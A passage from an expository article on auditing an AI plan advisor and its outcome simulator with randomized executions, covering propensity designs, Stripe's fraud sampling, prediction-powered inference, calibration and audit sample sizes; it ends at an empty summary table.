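The coin flip gives the most precise check of whether the top plan beats the runner-up, but the result is an average over many different pairs of plans. If there were five types of plan, ten pairs of types could occupy the top two places, leaving about 100 flips per pair. The average error could then be near zero even if the simulator overrated placements against courses and underrated them against apprenticeships.

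A uniform draw over all five plans can detect errors at any rank, even when the simulator wrongly puts a good plan last. But 80% of the people in the draw get a plan that the advisor ranked below first, and each rank has only 200 outcomes. Using *k* = 3 would be a compromise, with about 333 outcomes for each of the top three plans.

A draw weighted by score gives most people a highly ranked plan but can still select any plan. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) explains that concentrating the draw on actions with high rewards reduces variance, but risks missing information about other actions that a future policy might choose. In the table, the fifth-ranked plan has only 20 outcomes, which is enough to notice a disaster but not an error of ten percentage points.

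If the five scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, propensities proportional to them range only from 23% to 17%, which is almost a uniform draw. The service would have to use a steeper rule to favour the top plans substantially. Propensities based on scores also vary from person to person, so people whose fifth plan scored nearly as well as their first will be overrepresented among those who get the fifth, and the analyst has to correct for this with weights. If the propensities depend only on rank, as they do in the table, the groups who get each rank are comparable, and the analyst can compare their simple averages.

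Systems that display a list can test lower-ranked options without moving anything far. The algorithm in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* groups search results into neighbouring pairs and swaps each pair with 50% probability, so no result moves more than one place. In *Evaluation of Explore-Exploit Policies in Multi-result Ranking Systems*, Yankov, Berkhin and Li (2015) experiment only in the last displayed position and suggest a minimum score for candidates. Such limits protect users from bad results but give every excluded option a propensity of zero.

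### Options with zero propensity

If a plan has zero propensity, no amount of data about other plans can show how well it works. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the standard weighted estimate effectively gives a reward of zero to any plan that could not be drawn. Suppose a new advisor would choose the old advisor's third-ranked plan for 20% of people, and those plans succeed half the time. With data from the coin flip, the estimate of the new advisor's success rate will be too low by 0.2 × 0.5, or ten percentage points, even with unlimited data.

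Sachdeva and colleagues compared forbidding the unmeasured actions, filling in their rewards with predictions, and considering only policies that rarely use them. They found the last approach particularly effective for learning a good policy. In an audit, using the simulator to predict the missing rewards would be circular, because the audit is meant to check the simulator's scores.

The service could also change the options from one period to the next. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) gives an example that draws from actions 1, 2 and 3 in one batch and from 1, 2 and 4 in the next. An analyst can still evaluate a policy that uses all four, because each has a positive probability in at least one batch. The employment service might randomize between its first- and second-ranked plans in spring and between its first and third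 in autumn. The job market may change in between, but the top-ranked plan is used in both seasons, so its success rate would show a general change.

### Randomizing only near-ties

A service that doesn't want to give people apparently worse plans could randomize only when two plans have almost the same score. For example, when a person's top two plans are a placement and a course, the service could flip a coin if the scores differ by less than 0.05 and follow the advisor otherwise. According to the simulator's scores, anyone given the worse plan would then lose less than five percentage points.

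Owen and Varian (2018) analyse this kind of design in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*. In one of their examples, a study of college aid in Nebraska, the top-ranked students received aid, the lowest-ranked did not, and a lottery decided for those in the middle. The score that ranks people can come from a machine-learning model.

Even without a lottery, an analyst can estimate the effect by comparing people just above a cutoff with people just below it, since the two groups are nearly alike. But this gives the effect only at the cutoff. Owen and Varian calculated how much randomizing a middle band improves on a bare cutoff, using a simple model in which half the subjects receive the treatment and outcomes follow one straight line for treated subjects and another for untreated subjects. If the lottery covers a share Δ of the subjects, the design is $1 + 3\Delta^2(2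 - \Delta^2)$ times as efficient as a bare cutoff. Randomizing the middle fifth is 1.24 times as efficient, and randomizing the middle half is 2.3 times as efficient. Randomizing everyone is four times as efficient, so it needs a quarter as many subjects for the same precision.

Those figures assume that the straight lines continue outside the band, which is doubtful for the employment service. Suppose the simulator predicts that some people have a 75% chance with a placement and 50% with a course. They always get the placement, so the service never learns whether the 25-point gap is real. The optimizer's curse is a reason to doubt it. Randomizing only near-ties can show that the simulator ranks similar plans correctly, but it leaves the largest predicted gaps untested.

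A small amount of randomness outside the band fixes this. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 cases are near-ties. The service could flip a coin in those and give the runner-up to a randomly chosen 2% of the other 7,000. That would yield about 140 outcomes for the runner-up in cases where the advisor saw a clear winner. Owen and Varian note that such small probabilities would not improve efficiency in their model, but would let an analyst rely on the randomization instead of the model. According to *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022), a rule with just two probability levels can be better than the usual 0%, 50% and 100% when the scores have a lopsided distribution or the organisation cannot treat half the subjects.

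### Stripe's fraud system

Stripe's fraud system is a well-documented industrial example of these choices. Manapat presented the method at a conference in 2015 and explained it in detail in a talk published in 2018, so this account may not describe Stripe's current system. A model gave each card payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocked payments that scored above 50. Stripe couldn't see whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent, so it let through some payments that it would otherwise have blocked.

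In the first design, each payment with a score above 50 had a 5% chance of going through. Since one in 20 passed, each one that passed counted as 20 in the analysis. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and Stripe lets 5,000 of them through. If 4,000 of those prove fraudulent, the 100,000 include an estimated 4,000 × 20, or 80,000, frauds. Stripe directly observes another 10,000 frauds among the payments that scored below 50. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

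The later design replaced the flat 5% with a probability that fell as the score rose. In Manapat's illustration, a payment with a score of 55 has a 30% chance of going through, and one with a score of 65 has a 20% chance. For scores near 100, the chance might be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

This is cheaper because the company loses less money to frauds it could have predicted. A payment that scores 51 may well be genuine, so letting it through is often harmless and teaches the company something new. Letting through a payment that scores 100 will almost certainly lose money and confirm the model's prediction. Suppose 10,000 payments score near 100 and all are fraudulent. The flat rule lets about 500 through, while a propensity of one in 10,000 lets through one on average.

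The saving comes with a much noisier estimate. Under the flat rule, the estimated number of frauds in this group would typically be within about 440 of the true 10,000. Under the later rule, there is a 37% chance that no payment passes and the estimate is zero. If one passes, the estimate is 10,000, and if two pass, it is 20,000. Stripe had this problem when it tracked its results over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window.

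A minimum propensity would limit the jumps. With a floor of 0.01, about 100 of the 10,000 payments would pass, and none would have a weight above 100. Weighting residuals instead of outcomes also reduces the jumps when the scores are accurate, because a fraud predicted with 99% confidence has a residual of only 0.01. But when a confident prediction is wrong, the residual is close to 1 in size and still gets the full weight.

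### Running the draw

The service should save each recommendation and its score before the draw. If the simulator rescored plans after staff knew which ones they would execute, a routine update could make the audited scores more accurate than the rest, and the audit would then not show how accurate the service's other scores are. The record should include the versions of the advisor and simulator, since either may change during the year.

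Neither the advisor nor the caseworkers should control the draw or be able to predict it. A caseworker who dislikes the result might re-enter the case to get another draw. An advisor that receives the result as an input could learn to give more cautious advice in audited cases. The quotas in stratified lotteries can also make draws predictable. If the service picks one of every 25 cases in a score band and has not picked any of the first 24, a caseworker keeping count knows that the next case will be selected. A central office can prevent repeat draws and prediction by making the draws itself, allowing only one per unit, and keeping the count private.

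When the draw selects a runner-up, the caseworker needs to know the plan but not its rank. Staff may put less effort into a plan they know the advisor considered second-best, and the resulting lower success rate would look like an error in the simulator.

The log should cover every case, whether or not the lottery selected it. Lecuyer and colleagues say each record needs at least the facts known at the time of the decision, the action, the outcome and the propensity. Stripe recorded each payment's score and propensity, what the original rule would have done, and what the system actually did. For the employment service, a complete record would contain all five plans with their scores and propensities, the result of the draw, and the plan the client followed, which may differ from the assigned one. With all five propensities, an analyst can later evaluate an advisor that does not exist yet.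 Reconstructing propensities afterwards is risky because someone has to infer what the software did from old code or patterns in the data.

The service should also write down how it will define the outcome and analyze the results before it sees any of them. "Finds a job within six months" could include or exclude a weekend job, and the choice might change the estimated bias by several points. The plan should name the subgroups too. If an analyst runs independent tests on 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an error even if the simulator is accurate for all of them.

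### Using randomness that already exists

Some systems already make random choices, which an auditor can use without running a new lottery. Lecuyer and colleagues give the example of Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. When Redis runs out of space, it picks a random sample of items as candidates for removal. To learn from these choices, the researchers had to add logging and search ahead in the logs to find when someone next requested each removed item.

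The researchers had the most success with a system that had no randomness. Microsoft's Azure cloud service always waited ten minutes before rebooting an unresponsive machine, so its logs showed what would have happened after any shorter wait. The researchers pretended to choose a waiting time at random for each machine and hid the results for the other times. With 3,500 records, their estimate of a new policy's performance had a median error of 8%. They could check the estimate against the full logs, but an employment service has no such logs.

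The employment service may have usable lotteries of its own. If a popular course fills its last places by lot, the winners and losers are comparable, and the service can use the winners' outcomes to check the course's scores for people who applied. The scores must date from before the lottery, and the result may not hold for people who never wanted the course. Assigning clients to caseworkers in rotation is also close to a lottery, but it randomizes only the caseworker, whose judgment still determines the plan, as in the Swiss pilot.

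## Estimating the error and correcting the scores

After the audit, the employment service has a score for every recommended plan and a real outcome for a few of them. It can combine the two to estimate how often the recommended plans would really succeed, and it can use the residuals to adjust the scores.

### The corrected average

In an example year, the 10,000 recommended plans have a mean score of 0.62, and a lottery picks 400 of them for execution. Those 400 plans have a mean score of 0.61, and 204 of the 400 people, or 51%, find work. The mean residual is 0.51 − 0.61 = −0.10, so the simulator is too optimistic by an estimated ten percentage points. Adding the mean residual to the mean of all 10,000 scores gives 0.62 − 0.10 = 0.52, the estimated success rate of the advisor's recommendations.

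In symbols, with $N$ recommendations and a set $A$ of $n$ audited ones:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The estimate is 0.52 rather than 0.51 because the audited plans happened to score slightly lower than the rest. Their success rate is therefore probably a little low too, so the formula adds 0.01 to correct for this.

This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. It estimates a mean from many model predictions plus a correction measured on a few real outcomes. The name dates from 2023, but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. An auditor can therefore use what survey researchers know about strata, unequal sampling and sample sizes.

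The estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. The lottery gives every recommendation the same chance of execution, so over all possible draws the audited mean residual averages out to the mean residual of all $N$ recommendations. Write $\bar f$ for the mean score of all $N$ and $\bar Y$ for the mean outcome if caseworkers executed them all. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = \bar f + (\bar Y - \bar f) = \bar Y .$$

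The simulator's scores cancel out of the corrected estimate on average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same argument for opinion surveys. If the simulator gave every plan a score of 0.90, the mean residual would be −0.39 and the estimate would be 0.51, which is the success rate of the audited cases. If the simulator produced random numbers, the estimate would still be right on average, but it would be noisier.

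The argument depends on the lottery and on having the outcomes of everyone it selects. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, every method they tried was biased, including a plain average of the observed outcomes. The same problem would arise here if people who found work stopped answering the service's letters.

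### How precise the estimate is

The standard error of the corrected average is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.40/20 = 0.02, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.56. The interval for the simulator bias is −0.14 to −0.06, so the simulator's overestimate is unlikely to be due to chance.

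Mozer points out that the interval can be for the success rate among these 10,000 people or for the rate in the wider population they came from. The population rate is slightly more uncertain, but with hundreds of audits and thousands of scores the difference is negligible, and both intervals here round to 0.48 to 0.56.

Without the simulator, the service would have only the 400 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The standard error would be 0.025 and the interval 0.46 to 0.56. Reaching a standard error of 0.02 from outcomes alone would take (0.50/0.02)² = 625 executions, so 400 audits combined with the scores give about the same precision as 625 audits alone.

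A constant error does not reduce this gain. If the simulator's scores are too high by exactly 0.10 for everyone, the correction removes the error and the estimate is as precise as it would be with a perfect simulator. The gain depends on whether scores are higher for people who find work than for people who don't. A large gain is hard to achieve with yes-or-no outcomes, because even a correct score of 0.62 leaves a large residual whether or not the person finds work. A residual standard deviation of 0.40 requires widely spread scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. If people's real chances varied with a standard deviation of only 0.10, 400 audits with a perfect simulator would be only as precise as about 417 audits without one.

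Some simulators play out one imaginary job search per person and report a 1 or a 0. In the example, such a simulator would double the variance of the residuals even if it gave everyone exactly the right chance. The residuals' standard deviation would be 0.57, which is larger than with no simulator. The service should run such a simulator many times per person and use the average as the score.

### Unequal propensities

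If some cases are more likely than others to enter the audit, the service divides each residual by its propensity:

$$\hat\theta_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in A}\frac{Y_i - f_i}{p_i}$$

Stripe used these same weights for its payments, and they make each case contribute its residual once on average. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) confirms that this version is also unbiased, however good or bad the predictions are, as long as the predictions don't depend on the sample. Every propensity must be above zero, a condition that *High-Dimensional Variance Estimation for the Generalized Regression Estimator* (2026) states explicitly for the survey version.

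The earlier design reserves 100 of the 400 executions for the 500 people over 60, so each of them has a propensity of 0.2 and a weight of 5. Younger people have a propensity of about 0.032 and a weight of about 31.7. If the mean residual is −0.20 in the older group and −0.08 in the younger one, the unweighted average of the 400 residuals is −0.11. The weighted estimate is −0.086, which is correct because older people make up only 5% of cases.

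When each case is drawn independently, the number selected varies. If a 4% lottery among 10,000 people happens to select 420, their weights add up to 10,500, which would inflate a bias of −0.10 to −0.105. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 10,000 prevents this and adds only a tiny bias of its own.

The weighted formula can also estimate the results of a rule the service never followed, such as giving everyone the runner-up plan. Under the coin-flip design, every runner-up has a propensity of 0.05, so caseworkers execute about 500 of the 10,000. The service multiplies the residual of each executed runner-up by 20, adds up the results, and divides the total by 10,000. It then adds this correction to the average score of all 10,000 runner-ups. Researchers in causal inference call this method *augmented inverse propensity weighting*.

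### Relying less on a weak simulator

A weak simulator can make the corrected average less precise than the average of the outcomes alone. Suppose the scores still have a standard deviation of 0.30, but their correlation with the outcomes is only 0.2. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for the outcomes, so the corrected average from 400 audits is only as precise as a plain average of about 357 outcomes.

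Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a tuning factor λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the scores:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A} f_i\right)$$

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. When the audited cases are part of the scored ones, as here, the most precise choice is

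$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

the slope of a regression of outcomes on scores. (Angelopoulos and colleagues' version also divides by $1 + n/N$, because they treat the audited and unaudited cases as separate sets.) For the weak simulator, λ* is 1/3 and the 400 audits are worth about 417. For the simulator in the main example, λ* is about 1, so tuning changes nothing.

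*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any tuning factor λ fixed in advance. The part in brackets averages zero over all possible lotteries, and multiplying it by a constant keeps that average at zero. The choice of λ affects only how precisely the service estimates the real success rate. It does not correct the scores, and the simulator bias is still the plain mean residual of −0.10, even when λ is small.

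Using one factor for everyone may work poorly, because a simulator might predict well for people who lost their jobs recently and badly for people who have been out of work for years. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions only where they are informative can reduce the variance more than using them everywhere. The service would first need enough outcomes to learn for which groups the predictions are informative.

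### Small audits

The service usually has to estimate λ from the audited outcomes themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned estimate is then at least as precise as the plain average of the outcomes, but their proof assumes many outcomes. For smaller numbers of audits, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, with normally distributed data, the tuned estimate is better than the plain average only if the correlation between scores and outcomes is larger in size than $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of audits. With 400 audits the threshold is 0.05, which any useful simulator should exceed, but with 20 audits it is 0.24.

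The loss below the threshold is small. With 20 normally distributed outcomes, tuning a worthless simulator adds about 5% to the variance. False confidence is a more serious problem. Mani and colleagues show that choosing λ and estimating the average from the same outcomes biases the estimate, and that the usual interval can be too narrow. To correct the bias, they estimate λ on one half of the outcomes, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results. This removes the bias but raises the threshold to 0.07 with 400 audits and 0.35 with 20.

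*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is more reassuring about small samples. In its simulations with normally distributed data, estimating λ from as few as 20 outcomes gave almost the same chance of detecting a real difference as using the ideal λ.

I would not rely on that reassurance for yes-or-no outcomes with a very high or low success rate. If 95% of plans succeed, there is a 36% chance that 20 audits contain no failure. The estimated λ is then zero, the estimated success rate is 100%, and the usual interval has zero width. For an audit that small, the service needs an interval designed for small samples and should fix λ beforehand, perhaps at the value from an earlier audit.

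### Outcomes that the simulator has already seen

All these results assume that nobody fitted the simulator to the audited outcomes. If the service retrains the simulator on the 400 outcomes and it memorises them, every audited residual is zero and so is the estimated bias, but the scores of the other 9,600 plans may be as inflated as before. Ordinary retraining causes a milder form of the same error. For example, when Song and colleagues predicted house prices from satellite images and reused the training data for the correction, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value too often. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) traces the bias to fitted predictions that depend on which cases the sample included.

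The service can still retrain the simulator on its audits if it computes each case's residual with a version that wasn't trained on that case. It could split the 400 cases into five groups of 80, retrain the simulator on four, compute residuals on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been held out once. In simulations with 2,000 cases, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that this kind of splitting brought 95% intervals close to their stated coverage when at least 20% of cases had outcomes. With 10%, the intervals missed the true value slightly too often.

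### Robot trials

Robot researchers have a similar problem, because real trials take more staff time than simulated ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply prediction-powered inference to tests of a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects, a method they call SureSim. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph, so that every real trial had a simulated counterpart with the same object and starting position. They then added hundreds or thousands of simulated trials with objects from an existing library.

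The researchers tested two control systems, one trained only to move a tomato and one based on π0, a general-purpose robot model. They used 60 paired trials for each estimate and compared its interval with one based on real trials alone.

| Setting | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of residuals | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-trained system, many objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
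| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last setting the robot's average score was 0.98 out of 1, which left almost no failures to predict. The residuals varied twice as much as the real scores, so the simulator only added noise.

The savings in the first setting are smaller than the variances suggest. Halving the variance should make 60 trials nearly as informative as 120, but the interval narrowed by only 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16. This is probably because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are valid at any sample size, which are more conservative than the ones in the employment example.

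To use the extra simulated trials, Badithela and colleagues also assume that the library objects resemble the real ones. In the second setting, simulated scores averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. Because of that gap, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the robot will face objects like those in the library, 0.78 may be the better figure. If not, it is wrong, and more simulation won't help. The employment service doesn't need this assumption because it draws its 400 audits from the same 10,000 cases that it scores, so the two sets can differ only by chance.

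Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *Beyond Binary Success*, using only 20 real trials at a time. They tested a newer model, π0.5, on a grasping task with three sets of 20 paired trials. The real trials alone gave success rates between 55% and 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points across the sets. Correction reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and moved one estimate from 55% to 66%, close to the 65% from a larger real sample.

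That improvement is probably mostly luck. Three sets are too few to measure a spread reliably. The simulator and the real robot also agreed on success or failure in only 41 of the 60 paired trials, so the residuals had a variance of about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real outcomes. With those figures, the basic formula should usually make estimates vary more, and even the best tuning factor would reduce their standard deviation by only about 5%.

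### Correcting each score level

*Calibration* means adjusting simulator scores so that they match real outcomes on average, either overall or at each score level. Subtracting 0.10 from every score corrects the overall average, but the adjusted scores can still be wrong at every level. Suppose the 400 audited cases fall into four score bands of 100 people each:

| Mean score in band | Found work | Score minus 0.10 | Linear calibration | Isotonic calibration |
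|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.48 | 27% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.96 | 81% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

After the subtraction, the remaining errors are +0.03, −0.11, +0.13 and −0.05. They add up to zero, so the average score is right. But a client with an adjusted score of 0.38 really has about a 27% chance of finding work, and one with a score of 0.70 has about an 83% chance.

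*Binned calibration* replaces each score with the success rate in its band. It can fit any pattern of errors, but a rate based on 100 people is typically off by about four percentage points by chance, and narrower bands give noisier rates because they contain fewer people.

*Linear calibration* fits a straight line through the scores and outcomes. It estimates only two numbers, so it works with fewer audits. It is a good choice when scores are too extreme or too close to the middle across the whole range. In this example the errors don't follow a line, and the result hardly differs from subtracting 0.10.

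*Isotonic calibration* fits the outcomes as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the score rises. If a higher-scoring group succeeded less often than the group below it, the method merges the two. Here the highest band succeeded 81% of the time and the next highest 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so both get 0.82. In practice the method works on individual cases instead of bands chosen beforehand, and it needs enough outcomes at each score level to avoid fitting noise.

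A first audit of 400 cases is large enough to make an overall correction and to estimate the error roughly in four or five score bands. Here the errors in the middle bands, −0.11 and +0.13, are around three times what chance would typically produce, which justifies isotonic calibration. The service should check the new scores on outcomes not used to fit them, for the same reason it separates retraining from auditing.

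Errors can also cancel within a score level. If half the plans in the third band are placements that succeed 73% of the time and half are apprenticeships that succeed 93% of the time, the band average is 83%. A calibrated score of 0.82 is then about ten points too high for the placements and about ten points too low for the apprenticeships.

### When a correction changes the ranking

Subtracting the same amount from every score cannot change which plan comes first, and neither can a linear calibration with a positive slope. Isotonic calibration never reverses the order of two plans, but it can turn a clear preference into a tie, and the service could then choose the cheaper plan. Binned calibration can reverse the order, sometimes for no good reason. In the table, it would put a plan with a score of 0.80 ahead of one with 0.96 because of two people in a hundred.

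A correction can fix a wrong ranking only if it depends on something other than the score, such as the type of plan. In the earlier example, a placement scores 0.62 and a course scores 0.58, and the mean residual is −0.10 for placements and zero for courses. Correcting each type separately gives 0.52 for the placement and 0.58 for the course, so the course moves ahead.

A pooled correction would miss this. With equal numbers of both plans in the audit, the pooled mean residual is −0.05, and the corrected values are 0.57 and 0.53. The placement still leads by four points when it should trail by six. Mozer shows that the pooled correction cancels whenever an analyst subtracts one option's value from another's. The comparison is still off by the difference between the two options' mean residuals, and collecting more outcomes does not shrink this error. The service should therefore estimate a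 separate correction for each option it wants to compare, which takes more executions.

A correction can change a decision even if it doesn't change the ranking. If the service pays for a plan only when the chance of a job is at least 55%, a typical recommendation qualifies at 0.62 but not at 0.52. The correction can also change the decision when the service compares a plan with an alternative whose success rate it already knows from real outcomes.

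### A test with AI judges

Developers who compare versions of a chatbot often use a cheap language model, called a judge, to grade the answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether a small number of more expensive grades could correct the judge's grades. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and five *policies* (versions of a chatbot), one of which was deliberately unhelpful. The expensive grades, which they call the oracle, came from another model, GPT-5, not from users or other real-world outcomes.

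The method uses isotonic calibration to convert the judge's scores into predicted oracle grades, with an optional adjustment for features such as answer length. It fits this conversion on one policy's answers. For every other policy, it uses a small sample of oracle grades to test whether the mean residual is still zero.

With oracle grades for 5% of the sample, the method put pairs of policies in the right order 99% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and oracle shares that Landesberg and Narayan tried, the figure was 94%. The uncorrected judge's 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, because they allowed for chance variation in the scores but not for the judge's bias. Intervals that included the uncertainty of the calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time.

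The conversion worked for three of the other policies but failed for the unhelpful one, whose oracle grades were 0.31 lower than predicted. Landesberg and Narayan's rule is then to recalibrate on that policy's own answers or to make no claim about its absolute quality. The employment service should follow a similar rule whenever it retrains its advisor.

The experiment shows that a few expensive grades can correct many cheap ones. But because the oracle was a model, the experiment does not show that either set of grades matches what users want.

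Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate other policies from one policy's logged answers, using weights based on propensities. The weighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% to 47% of the time, no better than guessing, because the logged policy rarely wrote answers like the other policies' answers. The employment service has only five plans to choose from, so it can give each one a reasonable propensity. If its advisor wrote free-form advice instead, almost every piece would be new, and the service would have to execute a fresh sample from each new version of the advisor.

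## How many executions an audit needs

The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40, so the employment service can estimate the simulator bias to within about 0.04 from its 400 executions. That many executions is plenty for some questions and far too few for others, depending mostly on whether the service wants to know an average, a ranking or the rate of a rare event.

### Measuring an average

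To estimate the bias to within ±*h* with 95% confidence, the service needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2$$

executions, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. For *h* = 0.03 and σ = 0.40, that is 683. The same 683 executions also give the advisor's real success rate to within about ±0.03. A service with no simulator would have to use the standard deviation of the outcomes, 0.50, and would need 1,068 executions to get the success rate that precisely.

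The formula assumes that a lottery picks the cases, that cases do not affect one another, that the service learns every outcome, and that the sample is large enough for its average to be roughly normal. The service also needs to estimate σ before the audit starts, ideally from an earlier audit. If σ turns out to be 0.45, the service needs 865 executions instead of 683. If it expects to lose touch with 10% of clients, it should draw 759 clients to get 683 outcomes, although drawing more clients does not remove any bias caused by the missing outcomes.

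Estimating an average takes relatively few executions because the number needed hardly depends on the number of clients. A national service with a million clients would also need 683. Halving the margin to ±0.015, however, takes four times as many. Badithela and colleagues report that most robot studies rely on 20 to 40 real trials, which on their own can leave a margin of ±0.15 to ±0.22 around a success rate.

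Often the service only wants to know whether there is a bias large enough to act on. Say it will act if the 95% interval excludes zero, and it wants an 80% chance of acting when the true bias is 0.05 in either direction. (Statisticians call this chance the *power* of the test.) For a bias of size δ, it needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

which gives about 502 executions. The extra 0.84 provides the power. Without it, the formula gives 246, and an audit of that size would miss a bias of 0.05 half the time.

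Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 expensive grades to test whether a correction fitted to one chatbot still works for another. With the employment service's residuals, 200 executions would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.08, and 50 executions would have the same chance of detecting a bias of 0.16. Audits this small can catch a large error, such as the 0.31 that Landesberg and Narayan found for their unhelpful chatbot, but not an error of a few hundredths.

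In a second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used programming problems, which have real outcomes because a program either passes its tests or fails. An AI judge predicted whether each program would pass, and the researchers corrected its predictions with test results from one version of a coding system. They then measured the typical error in the estimated pass rates of two other versions. The error was 0.048 with no correction, 0.039 with 49 test results, 0.019 with 244 and 0.008 with 974. Going from 49 to 974 test results, about twenty times as many, cut the error to about a fifth, close to what the square-root formula predicts. The correction failed for two further versions, which these figures exclude, and more results from the first version would not have fixed that.

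### Measuring each office

The simulator can be badly wrong at one office even when its average bias across the country is small. To estimate the bias at each of its ten largest offices to within ±0.05, the service needs 246 executions per office, or 2,460 in all. The total rises in proportion to the number of offices because an execution in one office gives no direct information about the bias in another.

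Even then, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value. To be 95% sure that all ten contain the true values, the service would have to use wider intervals and execute about 505 plans per office. The extra executions are worthwhile if the head office will single out the worst-looking office for action.

### Comparing two plans

Suppose 52% of people find work with one plan and 48% with another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the service needs

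$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people on each plan, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in this formula. That comes to about 2,450 per plan, or 4,900 in all. Detecting that a single success rate differs by 0.04 from a known target would take only about 1,225. Comparing two plans takes four times as many because the service has to divide its executions between them, and the chance errors of both averages affect the result. The gaps between top-ranked plans are also often small, and a gap half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

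The simulator can reduce the number of executions needed if its scores predict outcomes well for both plans. The service can then compare the plans' mean residuals and add back the difference in their mean scores. With a residual standard deviation of 0.40, this takes about 1,570 people per plan.

The coin-flip design also needs fewer low-ranked executions than the formula gives, because the service can compare the 500 or so people a year who get the runner-up with all 9,500 who get the top plan. It therefore needs only about 1,290 people on the runner-up to detect a difference of 0.04 without using the scores, though reaching that number still takes more than two and a half years. To get an answer from one year's clients, the service would have to give the runner-up to about 1,430 people.

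Ranking all five plans takes even more people, because there are ten pairs to compare and keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% requires stronger evidence for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting any particular gap of 0.04, the service would need about 4,150 people per plan, which is more than two years' clients.

If two advisors are audited separately on 400 cases each, they must differ by about eight percentage points for an 80% chance of telling them apart, according to a formula that Landesberg and Narayan give for two independent estimates.

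### Ruling out rare harms

An average success rate is a poor measure of how often disasters happen, such as a plan that makes a client lose her benefits. If 1% of recommended plans ended in disaster, the chance of seeing none in *n* executions would be $0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 executions without a disaster rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* executions without a disaster rule out a rate of 3/*n* or more with the same confidence. The calculation assumes that staff recognise and record every disaster.

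An audit of only 299 executions gives a weak guarantee. A rate just under 1% could still mean almost 100 disasters a year among 10,000 clients. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 executions, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes 29,956, about three years' clients. The audit can also fail to rule out a 1% rate when the plans are fairly safe. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance of at least one disaster among the 299 executions. With exactly one disaster, ruling out a 1% rate takes 473 executions in total.

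Auditing for rare harms takes many executions because nearly all of them pass without incident. Distinguishing a plan that causes disasters in two cases per 1,000 from one that causes them in one per 1,000 would take about 23,500 people per plan. The simulator helps only if it can identify the few people at risk. Once the service follows the advisor in every case, it should therefore record disasters among all its clients instead of relying on an audited sample.

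The table gathers the results. Unless it says otherwise, σ is 0.40, confidence is 95% and power is 80%.

| Question | Calculation | Executions |
|---|---|---|
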